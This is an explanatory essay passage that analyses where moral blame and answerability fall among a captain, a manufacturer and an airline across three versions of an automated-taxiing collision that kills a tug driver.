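Suppose an automated airliner leaves its taxiway centreline and hits a tug, killing the driver. The table shows the captain's responsibility in three versions of this accident.

| What happened | Blame for the death | Broke an accepted duty | Must answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew ignored a clear warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system failed silently, with two seconds to act | No | Only if the captain was not keeping watch | Yes |
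| The crew engaged the system outside its permitted conditions | Yes, if those conditions caused the failure and the captain knew or should have known of the limit | Yes | Yes |

In the version with a warning, an alarm sounds ten seconds before the impact and the display shows the tug. The captain sees it and carries on with a checklist. The captain had both control and knowledge, so Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would all have grounds to blame the captain. The captain is not a moral crumple zone either, because he or she had real control.

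The captain would have a weak excuse for ignoring the alarm on a taxiway even if it was nearly always false. If only one alarm in 100 were real and each stop took a minute, stopping every time would cause 100 minutes of delay for each collision avoided. But the manufacturer that supplied such an alarm and the airline that tolerated it would also deserve blame for teaching crews to ignore it. This would not reduce the captain's blame, because shares of blame, unlike shares of damages, do not have to add up to 100%.

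In the silent failure, the nosewheel swings towards the tug without warning. Even an attentive pilot would need about two seconds to begin responding. The captain had no useful control, so it would be unfair to blame them for the death. Those who want the pilot to remain responsible can still reasonably insist that the captain explain what happened.

A captain who was reading messages when the nosewheel swung is harder to judge. If no attentive pilot could have stopped the aircraft, the captain is to blame for not watching but not for the death. If one attentive pilot in five would have stopped it, the captain's inattention deprived the tug driver of a 20% chance of survival, and some blame for the death is fair. Investigators would therefore have to find out what attentive crews do in the same situation, preferably by testing them in a simulator.

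Otherwise, the manufacturer may be responsible for the silent failure. It is to blame if it knew about the fault, or if its safety assessment relied on the crew reacting within two seconds. If it tested the system thoroughly and nobody could reasonably have found the fault, there may be a real responsibility gap, as with the lost Mars rover. The manufacturer would still have to correct the fault before the system taxied again.

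In the remaining version, the manual forbids automated taxiing when snow covers the markings, but the crew engages the system anyway. It follows the edge of a ploughed strip towards the tug, and the pilots again have two seconds to react. They cannot stop the aircraft in time, but this no longer excuses them because, like the drunk driver, they put themselves in that position. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* makes a similar distinction for autopilots, under which pilots are not to blame when an autopilot malfunctions but may be if they hand over control in a situation where they know it makes errors.

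Holding the captain responsible for the death also requires that the snow caused the accident. If a steering motor failed and would have failed on a dry day too, the captain broke a rule but is not to blame for the death. The captain would be less to blame if the manual used only the term "contaminated surfaces" without explaining how much snow that meant, or if the airline had pressed crews to use the system all winter. If the system could detect that it had lost the markings but still allowed the crew to engage it, the manufacturer would share the blame, because a simple lockout would have prevented the mistake.
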